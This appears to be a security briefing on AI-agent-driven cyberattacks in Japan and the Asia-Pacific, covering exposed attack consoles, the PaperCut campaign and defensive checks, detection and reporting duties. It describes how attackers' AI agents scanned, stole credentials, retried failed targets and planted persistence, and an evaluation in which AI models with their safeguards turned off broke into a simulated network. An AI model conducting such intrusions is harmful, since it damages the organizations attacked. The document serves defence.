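| **Censys** | November 5 | 1,465 | Exposed copies of ARTEX |
| **JPCERT/CC** | November 14 | About 1,000 | Servers suspected of use in AI-driven attacks, most with tools like ARTEX |

The figure of 1,465 comes from Censys' *ARTEX: Agentic Asbestos* (2026). JPCERT/CC's number is smaller even though it is not limited to ARTEX, perhaps because the center left out servers that showed no sign of hostile activity.

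ARTEX's developer had made the tool closed-source by October 9, and its GitHub page disappeared. Censys still found well over a thousand copies four weeks later, so closing the project did not remove the copies already installed. S2W and Censys may have searched differently, so comparing their results does not prove that ARTEX kept spreading.

### Why a server with the tool is not proof of an attack

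ARTEX won a Chinese competition for AI attack and defense agents in September, according to 정. A free tool that has just won a prize attracts students, hired testers and curious people, and security researchers install copies to study. As with CyberStrikeAI, the copies these groups run look much alike in a scan.

JPCERT/CC had more evidence than the title of a control page, because the servers it identified also seemed to be probing other systems. But servers used by hired security testers do this too, so probing alone does not prove a crime.

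The number of servers also differs from the number of attackers. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) reports that many of the exposed ARTEX consoles are on rented machines set up from templates. With a template, one customer can start twenty identical servers in an afternoon. As a hypothetical example, if 30 percent of 1,000 servers were harmless and each attacker ran five of the rest, there would be 140 attackers. If only 10 percent were harmless and each attacker ran two of the rest, there would be 450. The published counts don't show which set of assumptions is more realistic.

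Scans also miss operators who put the control page behind a firewall and those who, like the operator in Case C, work mostly by hand and may not have a control page.

The count of 1,000 servers makes it less surprising that TrendAI could find the three in Cases A, B and C, which have no known connection. The Straits Times does not report whether any of those three is among the 1,000. The count also further weakens the Chinese-language evidence, because a trait that hundreds of servers may share cannot identify a single operator.

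### What could identify the operators

Seized servers would be the best starting point. A full copy of a server's disk can include login records, keys and deleted files that the operator never meant to expose, but it would often lead only to the next rented machine. The attacker on South Korea's banks used about 20 addresses in about ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany, according to 정. Experts quoted in Financial News' *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사 착수했지만* (2026) expected the foreign relays to make the culprit hard to trace.

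Payment records could help investigators trace a machine to a person, because someone has to pay for rented servers and commercial models. The records are less useful if the operator paid with a stolen card or ran models at someone else's expense, as the operator in Case B apparently hoped to do.

A model provider's logs could show what the operator asked for, when, and from which account. They might also show how much of the work in Case A was done by AI. But the models used in all three cases are unknown, and an open model on a private server would have left no such logs.

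Each of these records can mislead by itself. A case against a named person would be much stronger if, for instance, the owner of the account that paid for a server had also logged in to it during the attacks. Security companies can rarely obtain such records without police help, and if the server, the payment company and the model provider are in three countries, the police need cooperation from all three.

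### Japan's official response

JPCERT/CC's investigation gave Japanese organizations a first estimate of the threat, but the center is a coordinating body without police powers. Its analyst Ken Sajo warned that AI use in cyberattacks was still at an early stage and that "more sophisticated attacks will increase in the future".

The Straits Times reported that Japan decided to set up a "cyber rescue team" after the wave of attacks, in addition to the emergency taskforce that the ruling party had called for in October. The name suggests that the team will help victims, which could also aid the search for the attackers. A company in a hurry to restore its website can easily erase the logs that would link the break-in to a particular server. If the team saved those logs first, the police could compare them with the machines JPCERT/CC is tracking.

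## What Asia-Pacific security teams should check first

An organization can close the entry points to its network without knowing who is trying to get in. The entry points in TrendAI's cases exist far beyond Japan, and the operator in Case A also targeted Taiwan and Hong Kong, so Jungco (2026) wrote *CyberStrikeAI 44 AI Agents Target Japanese Organizations* for security teams across the Asia-Pacific region.

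Some of the most specific advice comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24, named the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with AI agents. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, lists them as credentials left in code repositories, configuration mistakes, default credentials, missing logins and weak APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). On December 1, the NCSC published a second post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the post told technical teams to start with whatever is connected to the internet, then take old systems offline, then strengthen the rest.

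TrendAI also puts public-facing systems first. It counted 607 security incidents that Japanese organizations disclosed from January to September 2026, compared with 594 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose 36 percent, from about 50 to 67, although some of the increase may come from organizations disclosing more.

| Check, in working order | Reason in the three cases | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|
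| **1. List everything reachable from the internet** | All three operators looked for exposed systems | NCSC, December |
| **2. Remove or isolate outdated web systems** | TrendAI found that attackers still get in through them | NCSC, December; TrendAI on limiting damage |
| **3. Replace default and reused passwords** | The GIS server in Case B | NCSC, November |
| **4. Close management pages on edge devices** | Management functions in Case C | Inference from Case C and the NCSC's general advice |
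| **5. Require a second login factor** | Stolen credentials in Case B, fake login pages in Case A | NCSC, December |
| **6. Clear credentials out of configuration files** | Credentials in configuration files in Case C | NCSC, November, on code repositories; inference for device files |
| **7. Update or isolate WebLogic servers** | WebLogic attacks in Case C | Inference from Case C |
| **8. Put AI services behind a login** | AI platforms targeted in Case B | Inference from Case B |

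Nearly all of this advice applies anywhere, but the Yamaha routers in the fourth check are mainly a Japanese concern. Japanese companies also have reason to look early at systems that handle gift codes and loyalty points. This is another inference, made because these systems appeared repeatedly among the targets GMO found.

### An inventory of what faces the internet

A team can't make this list from memory, so the best place to look is in records kept for other purposes. These include domain registrations, hosting and cloud invoices, internet contracts for each office, and the public logs of the certificates that websites need for secure connections. For example, the kitchenware company's prize-draw site has its own domain name, so it may be missing from the company's list of websites, but the hosting firm still bills for it. Subsidiaries and marketing departments often buy websites without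 telling the security team, so it is worth asking them directly.

Two separate searches give a rough idea of how much is still missing. Suppose that a search of invoices finds 240 systems and a search of certificate logs finds 200, with 160 on both lists. Together they have found 280 different systems. The invoices covered 160 of the 200 systems in the certificate logs, or 80 percent. If they also cover 80 percent of all systems, the total is

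240 ÷ 0.8 = 300

and about 20 are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because a system that one search misses is often hard to find in the other as well.

Each entry should include the system's purpose, its software and the data it can reach. KBY Technologies also recommends naming an owner for every service and marking those that staff could not patch within a day. The list is complete enough to use when every entry has an owner and an outsider's search finds nothing new. Most inventories fail later, when someone launches a new campaign site and nobody adds it. The finance department can prevent some of this by refusing to pay for hosting that is not on the list.

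### Outdated web systems

If a team can't scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, the NCSC advises planning to replace or remove it. Until then the team should assume an attacker may already be inside.

Based on incidents it has handled in Japan, TrendAI warns that a break-in at a public web server can harm the databases and other systems behind it. So besides taking down the prize-draw pages, the kitchenware company should archive any records it must keep, delete the site's account on the members' database and cancel the server. It should also remove the site's DNS entry, because otherwise a stranger may be able to claim the abandoned address at the hosting firm and publish pages under the company's name.

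To confirm the removal, someone outside the company's network can try to open the site by its name and by its IP address. A colleague can then check that the old account can no longer log in to the database. People often remove only the link from the main website, which hides the old site from customers, but scanners can still find it.

Some old systems have to stay because the business depends on them. A team can isolate such a system by admitting only known addresses or logged-in staff and giving it a separate copy of the few records it needs. This commonly fails because each new business partner needs access, and after a few years the list of permitted addresses may be so long that the system is barely isolated.

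### Default and reused passwords

The intruder in Case B needed only the GIS product's default username and password. A team can look up the default login for every product in its inventory and, with the owner's permission, try it. Cameras, databases and map servers need this check as much as websites do. The team should replace each working default with a password that no other system uses, because shared passwords are the kind of weakness that the attacker in the FortiGate campaign exploited.

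The check is complete when every default login fails, including the second account that some products have for maintenance staff. The factory password may return if someone resets a device or installs a spare.

The NCSC also urged organizations to apply rate limits to accounts, logged-in sessions and API tokens (the keys programs use instead of passwords). If an account allows ten attempts an hour, a list of 1,000 common passwords takes 100 hours to try. But a rate limit doesn't protect an account that still has its default password, because the first guess succeeds.

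### Management pages on edge devices

Employees may need to reach a VPN gateway from home, but only administrators need the page that changes its settings. The NCSC suggests moving many internet systems behind a company VPN or a central login system, and Case C is a good reason to do the same with management pages. Administrators would then connect to the internal network before opening the page.

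The team can run a first test from a phone on the mobile network, where the management page should not load. It should test both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, because a firewall rule may block only one of them. It should also look for other remote administration services reachable from outside. The test needs repeating because contractors sometimes open a management page for remote repairs and forget to close it.

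In Japan, Yamaha routers are worth a separate search because they are often in shops and branch offices, where a local contractor may have installed them years ago without telling headquarters.

Closing the page does not fix published flaws in the parts that must stay public, such as the employee login page. Edge devices still need the maker's updates, and teams should replace any model the maker no longer updates.

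### A second login factor

The NCSC recommends passkeys wherever possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere, particularly for administrators and remote access. A passkey replaces the typed password with a secret key on the user's device. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

The fake login pages that Case A's platform could generate show why the NCSC prefers passkeys. If an employee types a password and a phone code into a fake page, the attacker can use both on the real site before the code expires. A passkey works only with the website the user created it for, so the employee's device would not offer it to the fake page.

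Security teams should require a second factor for administrators first, then for everyone with remote access or email. They can check the result by listing the accounts that can still log in without one, since attackers need only one such account. The list is usually longer than expected and includes shared accounts, contractors' accounts and accounts used by old email programs that can't handle a second factor.

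A second login factor also doesn't stop attackers from exploiting a flaw that requires no login, so an organization with strong login security can still lose data through an old website.

### Credentials in configuration files

The operator in Case C used credentials from configuration files. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, over the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means that included reusing exposed credentials.

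Scanning tools can search code and configuration files for text that looks like a password or key. Teams should run them on backups and shared folders too, because administrators often save a copy of a router's configuration before changing it.

When a search finds a credential, the team should replace it before deleting it from the file. Someone may already have copied it, and code repositories keep old versions of files in which a deleted password is still readable. The team should store the new credential in a secrets manager, a program that gives credentials only to the software that needs them. The work is finished when the old credential no longer gives access to any system.

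This step often fails because a forgotten program still uses the old password. The program stops working, and someone restores the old password to get it running again. Giving each program its own account makes it easier to find out beforehand which program uses which password.

### WebLogic servers and AI services

A company can run WebLogic without knowing it, because the software may have come with an ordering or personnel system from another firm. The team should ask the people responsible for each large business application what it runs on. It should also close the administration console to the internet, since the public needs at most the application itself. The team can then compare the server's exact version with Oracle's list of fixes. Updates most often stall when the application's supplier supports only an old version. In that case, the team should isolate the server and give the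 supplier a deadline to support a newer one.

AI services are usually newer and easier to overlook. An employee may have set one up without a login for a two-week trial, and a department may now depend on it. Payments for cloud graphics processors and model subscriptions can reveal these services. Each one should require a login and, if only employees use it, stay on the internal network.

To test this, someone outside the network can request an answer from the model and try to open the workflow settings, both without logging in. The API needs its own test because a login sometimes protects only the web page. Each workflow should also have keys that grant only the access it needs, and each account should have a spending limit. The limit caps the bill if someone like the operator in Case B steals inference capacity, though it will not keep an intruder out.

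### Patch, isolate or switch off

It is often better to check whether anyone needs a system before patching it, though teams tend to start with patching. If two people look after 300 systems and each system takes an hour of maintenance a month, maintenance uses 300 of their 320 monthly working hours. Switching off 60 systems nobody needs would free 60 hours a month and leave attackers 60 fewer systems to try.

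If the business needs the system and a fix exists, patching is normally the best choice. The NCSC now wants organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours, which is much more realistic for 40 systems than for 300. Isolation suits a system that the business needs but cannot patch. It also gives teams more time when a fix exists but might break an important application.

Switching off a server that looks useless is also risky, because it may, for example, be sending invoices to a warehouse. A cautious team can disconnect it for two weeks and see whether anyone reports a problem before deleting it.

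A small team should keep the inventory and the simple tests in-house, because these depend more on knowing the business than on special skill. Scanning is harder to sustain. If a scan of 300 systems produces 900 warnings and each takes ten minutes to assess, the team needs 150 hours, nearly half its month. The team may therefore benefit more from a service that confirms which warnings are real than from one that finds more. A company that can afford only one penetration test should use it on the systems with the most sensitive data.

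The company could also run an AI penetration testing tool on its own systems. But the remaining open-source copies of CyberStrikeAI come from strangers who may have altered them. Agents can also disrupt a live service, and Faisal reports that some of the attacks the NCSC described caused downtime.

Japan's government announced a $63 million security package in November that includes an AI-powered vulnerability testing team, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*. The package may bring some public help, but a small company can't count on that team to test its website.

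### When a supplier runs the system

Yamaha Motor's incident began with unauthorized access at a contractor, and many smaller companies depend on contractors even more. The company usually can't patch such a system itself and may not even have permission to scan it. It can ask the supplier in writing:

- who installs updates, and how soon after release
- whether the management page is reachable from the internet
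- whether the supplier's own staff log in with a second factor
- whom to call at night to take the system offline

Vague answers about updates are a reason to treat the system as outdated. The most common failure is that the supplier maintains the server, the company maintains the website on it, and each believes the other is updating the software in between. Making one person responsible for each layer prevents this.

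Without the supplier's help, the company can also limit what the supplier could leak by sharing less data with it. A parcel delivery firm, for example, needs a customer's address but not their date of birth or ten years of orders.

### An invented example with 300 systems and two staff

The following company and its findings are invented. It sells household goods, has 300 internet-facing systems and employs two people for security. After their first inventory and scan, they rank each finding on three questions, with a score from 1 to 3 for each:

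- **Exposure:** one partner can reach the system (1), a longer list of approved addresses can (2), or anyone can (3).
- **Ease of entry:** the staff know of no weakness (1), a weakness takes some work or luck to use (2), or anyone could use it at once (3).
- **Data:** the system can reach only public information (1), internal business information (2), or personal data and credentials for other systems (3).

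They multiply the scores so a system with little to steal can't rank near the top just because it is open and easy to enter. An unknown counts as 3 until someone finds the answer, following the NCSC's advice to assume the worst about systems that nobody can check.

| Finding | Exposure × ease × data | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map server with its default password and customers' addresses | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 | Day: disconnect |
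| Forgotten campaign site connected to the members' database | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 | Day: disconnect and close its database account |
| Supplier-run recruitment site, software unknown | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 | Day: call the supplier |
| AI trial server with no login and a copy of internal sales reports | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 | Day: switch off |
| 14 branch routers with open management pages | 3 × 2 × 3 | 18 | Week: close the pages |
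| Staff VPN without a second factor | 3 × 2 × 3 | 18 | Week: administrators; month: everyone |
| WebLogic server for approved trade customers, missing a fix | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 | Month: test and install the fix |
| Outdated news site on its own server | 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 | Month: replace |

The four tasks for the first day take the two people about seven of their 16 hours. They spend the rest looking for signs that someone has already used the map server or the campaign site, so they disconnect both machines without wiping them.

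The AI server and the routers have the same score, but the staff deal with the AI server first because nobody depends on it and switching it off takes minutes. A mistake on a router could cut off a shop, so they change one, check that the shop still works and then do the other 13. At an hour each, the routers take 14 hours, and the administrators' logins take another eight.

The recruitment site has the highest possible score in the ranking, but the staff can only call the supplier and ask it to restrict access. If the supplier gives no clear answer by the end of the week, the staff plan to close the online application form and take applications by email while the supplier investigates.

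By the end of the month they have dealt with 21 systems, and the other 279 are on the normal update schedule. The scores rank the work but do not measure risk exactly, so a finding with 18 points is not twice as dangerous as one with 9. The news site would rank much higher if it shared a server with the online shop, because an intruder could then use it to reach the shop's data.

### How much good practice can prevent

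On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that "nearly everything" it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that security companies were tracking a similar rise.

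The UK's NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. It identified ARTEX as the framework attracting the most attention and also named Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. It did not name CyberStrikeAI, but the weaknesses closely match those in Cases B and C. TrendAI's claim about old entry points is more credible because the NCSC reached much the same conclusion from different attacks.

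The statement covers only attacks the NCSC saw. The NCSC described the current frameworks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, and warned that future ones might be stealthier. Attackers who already work quietly are probably underrepresented among those attacks, and may also be better at getting past ordinary defences.

"Best practice" is also such a broad standard that an investigator can find something the victim should have done differently after almost any break-in. A comparison of organizations that followed the advice with similar ones that did not would be better evidence, but neither Martin nor Faisal reports one.

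Following the advice everywhere is difficult too. A company that keeps 99 percent of its 300 systems in good order still has three weak ones. According to Faisal, the NCSC said that agents try every endpoint, parameter and credential they find, so they are more likely than a human intruder to reach all three.

A week later, the NCSC's December post drew attention to a test in which following many good practices did not keep the strongest AI models out of a simulated company network. The UK AI Security Institute had built the network, called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a route for an attacker. KBY Technologies reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

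The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The NCSC cautioned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-defended organization, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It expects openly available models to reach similar ability during 2027.

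The checks are still worthwhile for a small team because they remove the weaknesses that attackers are using now, but they can't guarantee safety against the strongest models. The NCSC thought defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks, though Zero Energy had no security team to look for them.

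## How to detect and contain an automated intrusion

Preventive checks leave fewer ways into a network, but some attackers will still get in. When AI agents carry out an attack, security teams have less time to react, and the tools they are looking for may change after every failed attempt.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut is software that schools and offices use to manage printing. Its maker published a security advisory on Thursday, August 27, 2026. The following Monday, an attacker who probably spoke Russian set up an empty workspace, downloaded the versions from before and after the fix, and compared them to find the flaws. The first break-in, at a target in Australia, came 3 hours and 55 minutes later.

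This timeline comes from GreyNoise, a security company whose sensors attract and record attacks. The attacker used hundreds of agents, which ran on a DeepSeek model through OpenAI's coding tool Codex. When the main wave began the next day, they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds:

26 ÷ 11 ≈ 2.4 seconds per organization

Their pace slowed, and they reached 78 organizations in the first hour, an average of one every 46 seconds. By September 2 the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Twelve of the installations were in Taiwan, 11 in Singapore and two in Japan.

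For a single victim, the time between the break-in and the loss of the whole network matters more. The attacker gained full administrator control at only 12 organizations, about 3 percent, which took 5 to 144 minutes. Elsewhere the agents had often collected credentials, but the attacker had not yet used them. Many victims therefore still had time to limit the damage if they noticed the break-in.

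Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* analyzes working files that the attacker left on an exposed server. The attacker's tools could process 200 targets at once and retry failed targets up to 100 times. One file sorted 291 failed targets by the cause of failure, so that the next attempt could address it. A defender who sees an attack fail should therefore expect a different one soon.

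### Ten hours inside a company

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes how agents gained root privileges in under ten hours during a ransomware attack. The attacker entered through a public API, and agents mapped the internal systems and searched the company's source code for passwords and access tokens. These gave access to the program that stored the company's secrets, including its master administrator credentials. The attacker then used stolen cloud keys to run further work on the company's own AI services.

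Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed around two weeks to carry out the attack, which took about ten hours. That makes the attack about 34 times as fast if the two weeks are counted around the clock, but only eight times as fast if they are counted as ten eight-hour working days. Some of the evidence for AI use comes from the attacker, who described it during ransom negotiations and had a motive to sound formidable. Unit 42 also found calls to several models, as well as files used to pass information between agents.

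One defense that worked was blocking unapproved changes to the files that define the company's cloud systems. The attacker tried to plant backdoors in those files and failed.

### What a patching deadline can achieve

Many organizations allow seven days to fix a critical flaw in an internet-facing system. Seven days are 168 hours, and

168 ÷ 4 = 42

so the deadline is 42 times as long as the PaperCut attacker's preparation. A 30-day deadline is 180 times as long.

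However, the four hours began only when the attacker started work, four days after the advisory. A company that installed the fix on the Friday would have been safe from this campaign. The last recorded break-ins happened on the sixth day, so a company that waited until the seventh could have met its own deadline and still had its print server broken into.

Even the fastest patching comes too late if attackers exploit a flaw before a fix is released. On October 21, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws known as PHP2Shell. Riley's *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (2026) reports that one of Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit them on October 17. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws or whether the attempt would have worked on a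 real system. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports a suspicious request to a different set of decoys about 16 hours before the fix, but those decoys could not show whether it would have succeeded either.

After the release, the internet company Cloudflare saw hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours and millions by the end of the day. Amazon concluded that organizations should set patching deadlines in hours and search their logs back to at least October 17. Searching the logs matters because patching does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

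Attempted attacks still far outnumbered successful ones. On October 23, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) found that dozens of experts knew of no successful attack and that Sophos had retracted a report of one. Five days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls.

According to figures from the security company VulnCheck, cited by GreyNoise, attackers exploited 28.96 percent of the known exploited flaws of 2025 on or before the day the flaws were published. Faster patching helps with the other 71 percent. When attackers exploit a flaw that early, a company depends on limiting what a compromised server can reach and on noticing the intruder.

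### Why indicators of compromise expire

A file fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing one character in the file produces a different code. If an agent writes a new tool for each victim, the fingerprint of the first victim's tool won't match the tool used on the second. GreyNoise published fingerprints, addresses and an account name from the PaperCut campaign but warned that the list was incomplete because the attacker had kept making changes "on the fly". AWS notes that attackers also rotate their internet addresses and domains.

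Some traces last longer. GreyNoise had been tracking one of the two PaperCut attack servers since early July, when it was attacking other products. Blocking this server would have cut off some of the attacker's tools, but it might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents launched the main wave through the other server.

Defenders can also search old logs for indicators, which takes little effort and can reveal past activity by a known attacker. But if the search finds nothing, it shows only that those particular indicators are not in the logs.

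### Behavior to watch, and its false alarms

An attacker can replace a tool in minutes but still has to find systems, log in, send commands and read data. Monitoring these actions works even when the tool is new.

Systematic probing usually comes first, but it causes the most false alarms. AWS found that scanners discovered a new decoy server within about 90 seconds and tried to break in about three minutes later, so an alarm for every probe would go off almost constantly. Source addresses can also be misleading. In one surge, GreyNoise counted about 242,000 addresses that were noise, while 702 in Hong Kong completed connections. When attackers rushed to exploit the PHP flaws, Fastly, which delivers and protects websites, had to separate the real attacks from two campaigns that looked similar.

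Probing from inside the network calls for a much faster response than probing from outside. In normal operation, the kitchenware company's prize-draw server would not probe the accounting system. The usual harmless sources of internal probing are inventory and monitoring programs, which the security team can list in advance.

Unusual logins include an administrator's account logging in to a machine it has never used and one account logging in to 20 machines at once. Unit 42 also recommends looking for rapid switches between refused and accepted logins, which can mean software is trying stolen credentials until some work. Business trips, new phones and scheduled programs with an outdated password cause similar patterns.

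New outbound connections are a good sign of an intrusion on servers that perform only a few tasks. A web server mostly answers visitors, so the team should investigate if it starts a connection to an unfamiliar address abroad, though it may only be fetching an update or sending data to a newly installed monitoring service. The same rule would be useless for office computers, which contact new addresses all day.

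Bulk reads of data come late in an intrusion but are closely tied to the harm. The members' website normally reads one customer's record at a time, so a request for all 200,000 is easy to notice. But backups and annual sales reports read just as much. The team can exempt the backup program's account from the alert at its usual hour, but exempting the whole database at night would let an intruder copy it then without raising the alert.

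Combining signs reduces the false alarms. Suppose a server makes one innocent new connection and one innocent bulk read every ten days, or once in 240 hours. If the two are unrelated, they will fall in the same hour only once in

240 × 240 = 57,600 hours

or about six and a half years. In practice they are sometimes related, because moving a database to a new supplier causes both. Staff should therefore announce such work beforehand.

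A decoy credential can also help. The team puts an unused username and password in a configuration file and sets an alarm for any attempt to log in with them. Agents that try every credential they find are likely to set off the alarm. Employees have little reason to try the decoy, though the company's own security scanner might cause a false alarm.

### What has to happen without a person

The main PaperCut wave began at 08:30 UTC, which was 17:30 in Tokyo and 04:30 in New York. If an alarm took one minute to appear and the person on call took 15 minutes to wake up and log in, the response would have started after 16 minutes. That would have been soon enough to interrupt the slowest takeover, which took 144 minutes, but not the fastest, which took five.

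Software should therefore take the first steps that are urgent and easy to reverse. Decisions that could stop the business or cannot be undone can wait for a person.

| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy logs to separate storage** | Software, continuously | An intruder may delete the originals |
| **Cut one server off the network but leave it running** | Software | Urgent, and staff can reconnect it |
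| **Suspend one account and end its sessions** | Software | Urgent, and affects one user or program |
| **Suspend all administrator accounts** | Person on call | Could lock out the people responding |
| **Take the online shop offline** | Person on call | Stops sales |
| **Wipe and rebuild machines** | Person | Destroys evidence |
| **Notify authorities and customers** | Person | Needs judgment, and most deadlines are in days |

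The cost of a mistake can help decide borderline cases. If isolating a server for 20 minutes costs $1,500 and prevents a $300,000 loss when the alarm is real, isolation pays as soon as the chance of a real attack exceeds

1,500 ÷ 300,000 = 0.5 percent

If taking the whole company offline for a day costs $100,000, the chance has to exceed 33 percent. The amounts are invented, and the calculation assumes that isolation prevents the entire loss.

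### How automatic containment goes wrong

A false alarm can cut off a working system, and an attacker can trigger one on purpose. If the software suspends any account after five wrong passwords, an outsider can lock out the whole sales department by entering five wrong passwords for each account. If it blocks any address that appears to send probes, the attacker can forge a supplier's address to get the supplier blocked. A team can limit this by requiring a completed connection before blocking, making blocks expire after an hour, and keeping one well-protected emergency account outside the automatic rules.

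Innocent people may also share an address with an attacker. The first attempt Amazon recorded to exploit the PHP flaws came through a commercial anonymization network, which has other customers. *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), from the security company Reput.io, argues that an address check on the early attempts rightly recommended "investigate" rather than "block".

If containment software suspends only one of an intruder's five stolen accounts, the intruder loses little and learns that someone has noticed. Unit 42 therefore recommends revoking credentials, ending sessions and isolating cloud accounts at the same time. But a simultaneous shutdown does more damage if the alarm is false, so a person should usually approve one that covers the whole company.

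The containment software needs extensive rights, which makes it a valuable target. An intruder who controls it could exempt their own machine or disconnect everyone else's. The software should have separate administrator accounts, and an alarm should go off when anyone changes its rules.

Even a deliberate shutdown can be hard to judge. Japanese banks took services offline because of the PHP flaws, although German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The banks acted before they could measure the danger. Corvin's later report of compromised firewalls makes their caution look more reasonable, but it does not show that anyone would have broken into the banks.

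### The response in order

Suppose that the kitchenware company's software has isolated the prize-draw server at night, after the server started an unfamiliar connection and read the entire members' database. The two people responsible for security can then work through six steps:

1. Preserve the logs. If the servers send copies elsewhere all the time, most of this is already done and does not delay isolation. The staff should also save the server's disk and memory before anyone restarts it, because a restart erases the memory.
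2. Isolate everything the intruder may have reached. The software cut off one server, but that server had a connection to the database, so the staff check the database server and any machine that shares its passwords.
3. Revoke credentials from a clean computer. This includes active sessions and program keys, since a new password does not always end a session that is already open. At the organizations where the PaperCut attacker gained full control, the agents copied the complete credential database. A victim in that position has to replace every password, not just the one that triggered the alarm.
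4. Search for persistence. In the Unit 42 case, the agents had prepared overlapping ways back through login keys, cloud accounts, small cloud programs, restart settings and the system that builds the company's software. If a team has a 90 percent chance of finding each of five such routes, it has only a 59 percent chance of finding them all (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Rebuilding from a copy made before the break-in is often safer than cleaning.
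5. Establish what data left. The names and addresses of 200,000 members, at 200 bytes each, take up only 40 megabytes, which can disappear in a day's ordinary traffic. The database's own record of what it sent is better evidence than the total volume. If those records are missing, the company has to assume that the intruder copied everything the server could read.
6. Report to the authorities. The staff should start this while the other steps are still under way, because the deadlines run from discovery.

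Rehearsing recovery is more valuable when attacks move fast. Renfrow, a practitioner quoted by SC Media, argued that when there is too little time for a human to react, recovery becomes "the control that matters most". A company can find out how long recovery takes by restoring one important system from backup before an attack.

### Reporting duties in Japan

In Japan, a business must report certain leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission and notify the people affected. The commission's *個人情報保護法改正に伴う漏えい等報告の義務化と対応について* (2022) explains that this duty covers leaks through unauthorized access, however few people they involve, and that it extends to suspected leaks. The kitchenware company therefore cannot wait for proof that its database was taken. According to a commission leaflet for businesses, the duty also applies when ransomware makes personal data unrecoverable.

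A separate duty took effect on October 1, 2026, for critical infrastructure operators designated by the government, such as electricity and gas companies. The official guide to the new system (2026) covers malicious software, unauthorized access and disruption of operations, as well as events that could lead to them.

| Who reports | To whom | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any business with a possible leak of personal data through an intrusion** | Personal Information Protection Commission | Within about 3 to 5 days of discovery | Within 60 days of discovery |
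| **Holders of the PrivacyMark, a Japanese privacy certification** | Their assessment body | Within about 3 to 5 days | In principle within 30 days |
| **Designated infrastructure operators** | The responsible minister and the prime minister | "Promptly" | Within 30 days |

The PrivacyMark deadlines come from JIPDEC's *事故報告の流れ* (2022). The commission usually requires a final report within 30 days, but allows 60 when the leak may result from a malicious act. In a sample report to the commission, the business discovers a leak on May 2, sends its first report on May 7, and sends its final report on June 17, 46 days after the discovery.

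On November 6, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for attacks on infrastructure operators to be reported within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest, according to 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026). This is a target, and the legal wording is still "promptly". The first report needs to contain only what the operator knows at that point.

A company does not come under the infrastructure duty just because it does business with such an operator, as the law firm Miyake explains in *サイバー対処能力強化法* (2026). But Trend Micro expects the law to affect many suppliers, so a supplier should check whether its contracts require it to warn the operator. Ministries and the police may also ask victims for reports during the first response, which Miyake's *サイバー攻撃事案報告制度の最前線* (2025) calls an excessive burden. A common form is already in use to reduce the duplication.

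Reporting an intrusion early mainly helps other organizations. In the PaperCut campaign, about half of the 440 known break-ins happened on September 2, the day after the main wave began. A same-day warning from the first victims could have given many later victims time to disconnect their print servers.
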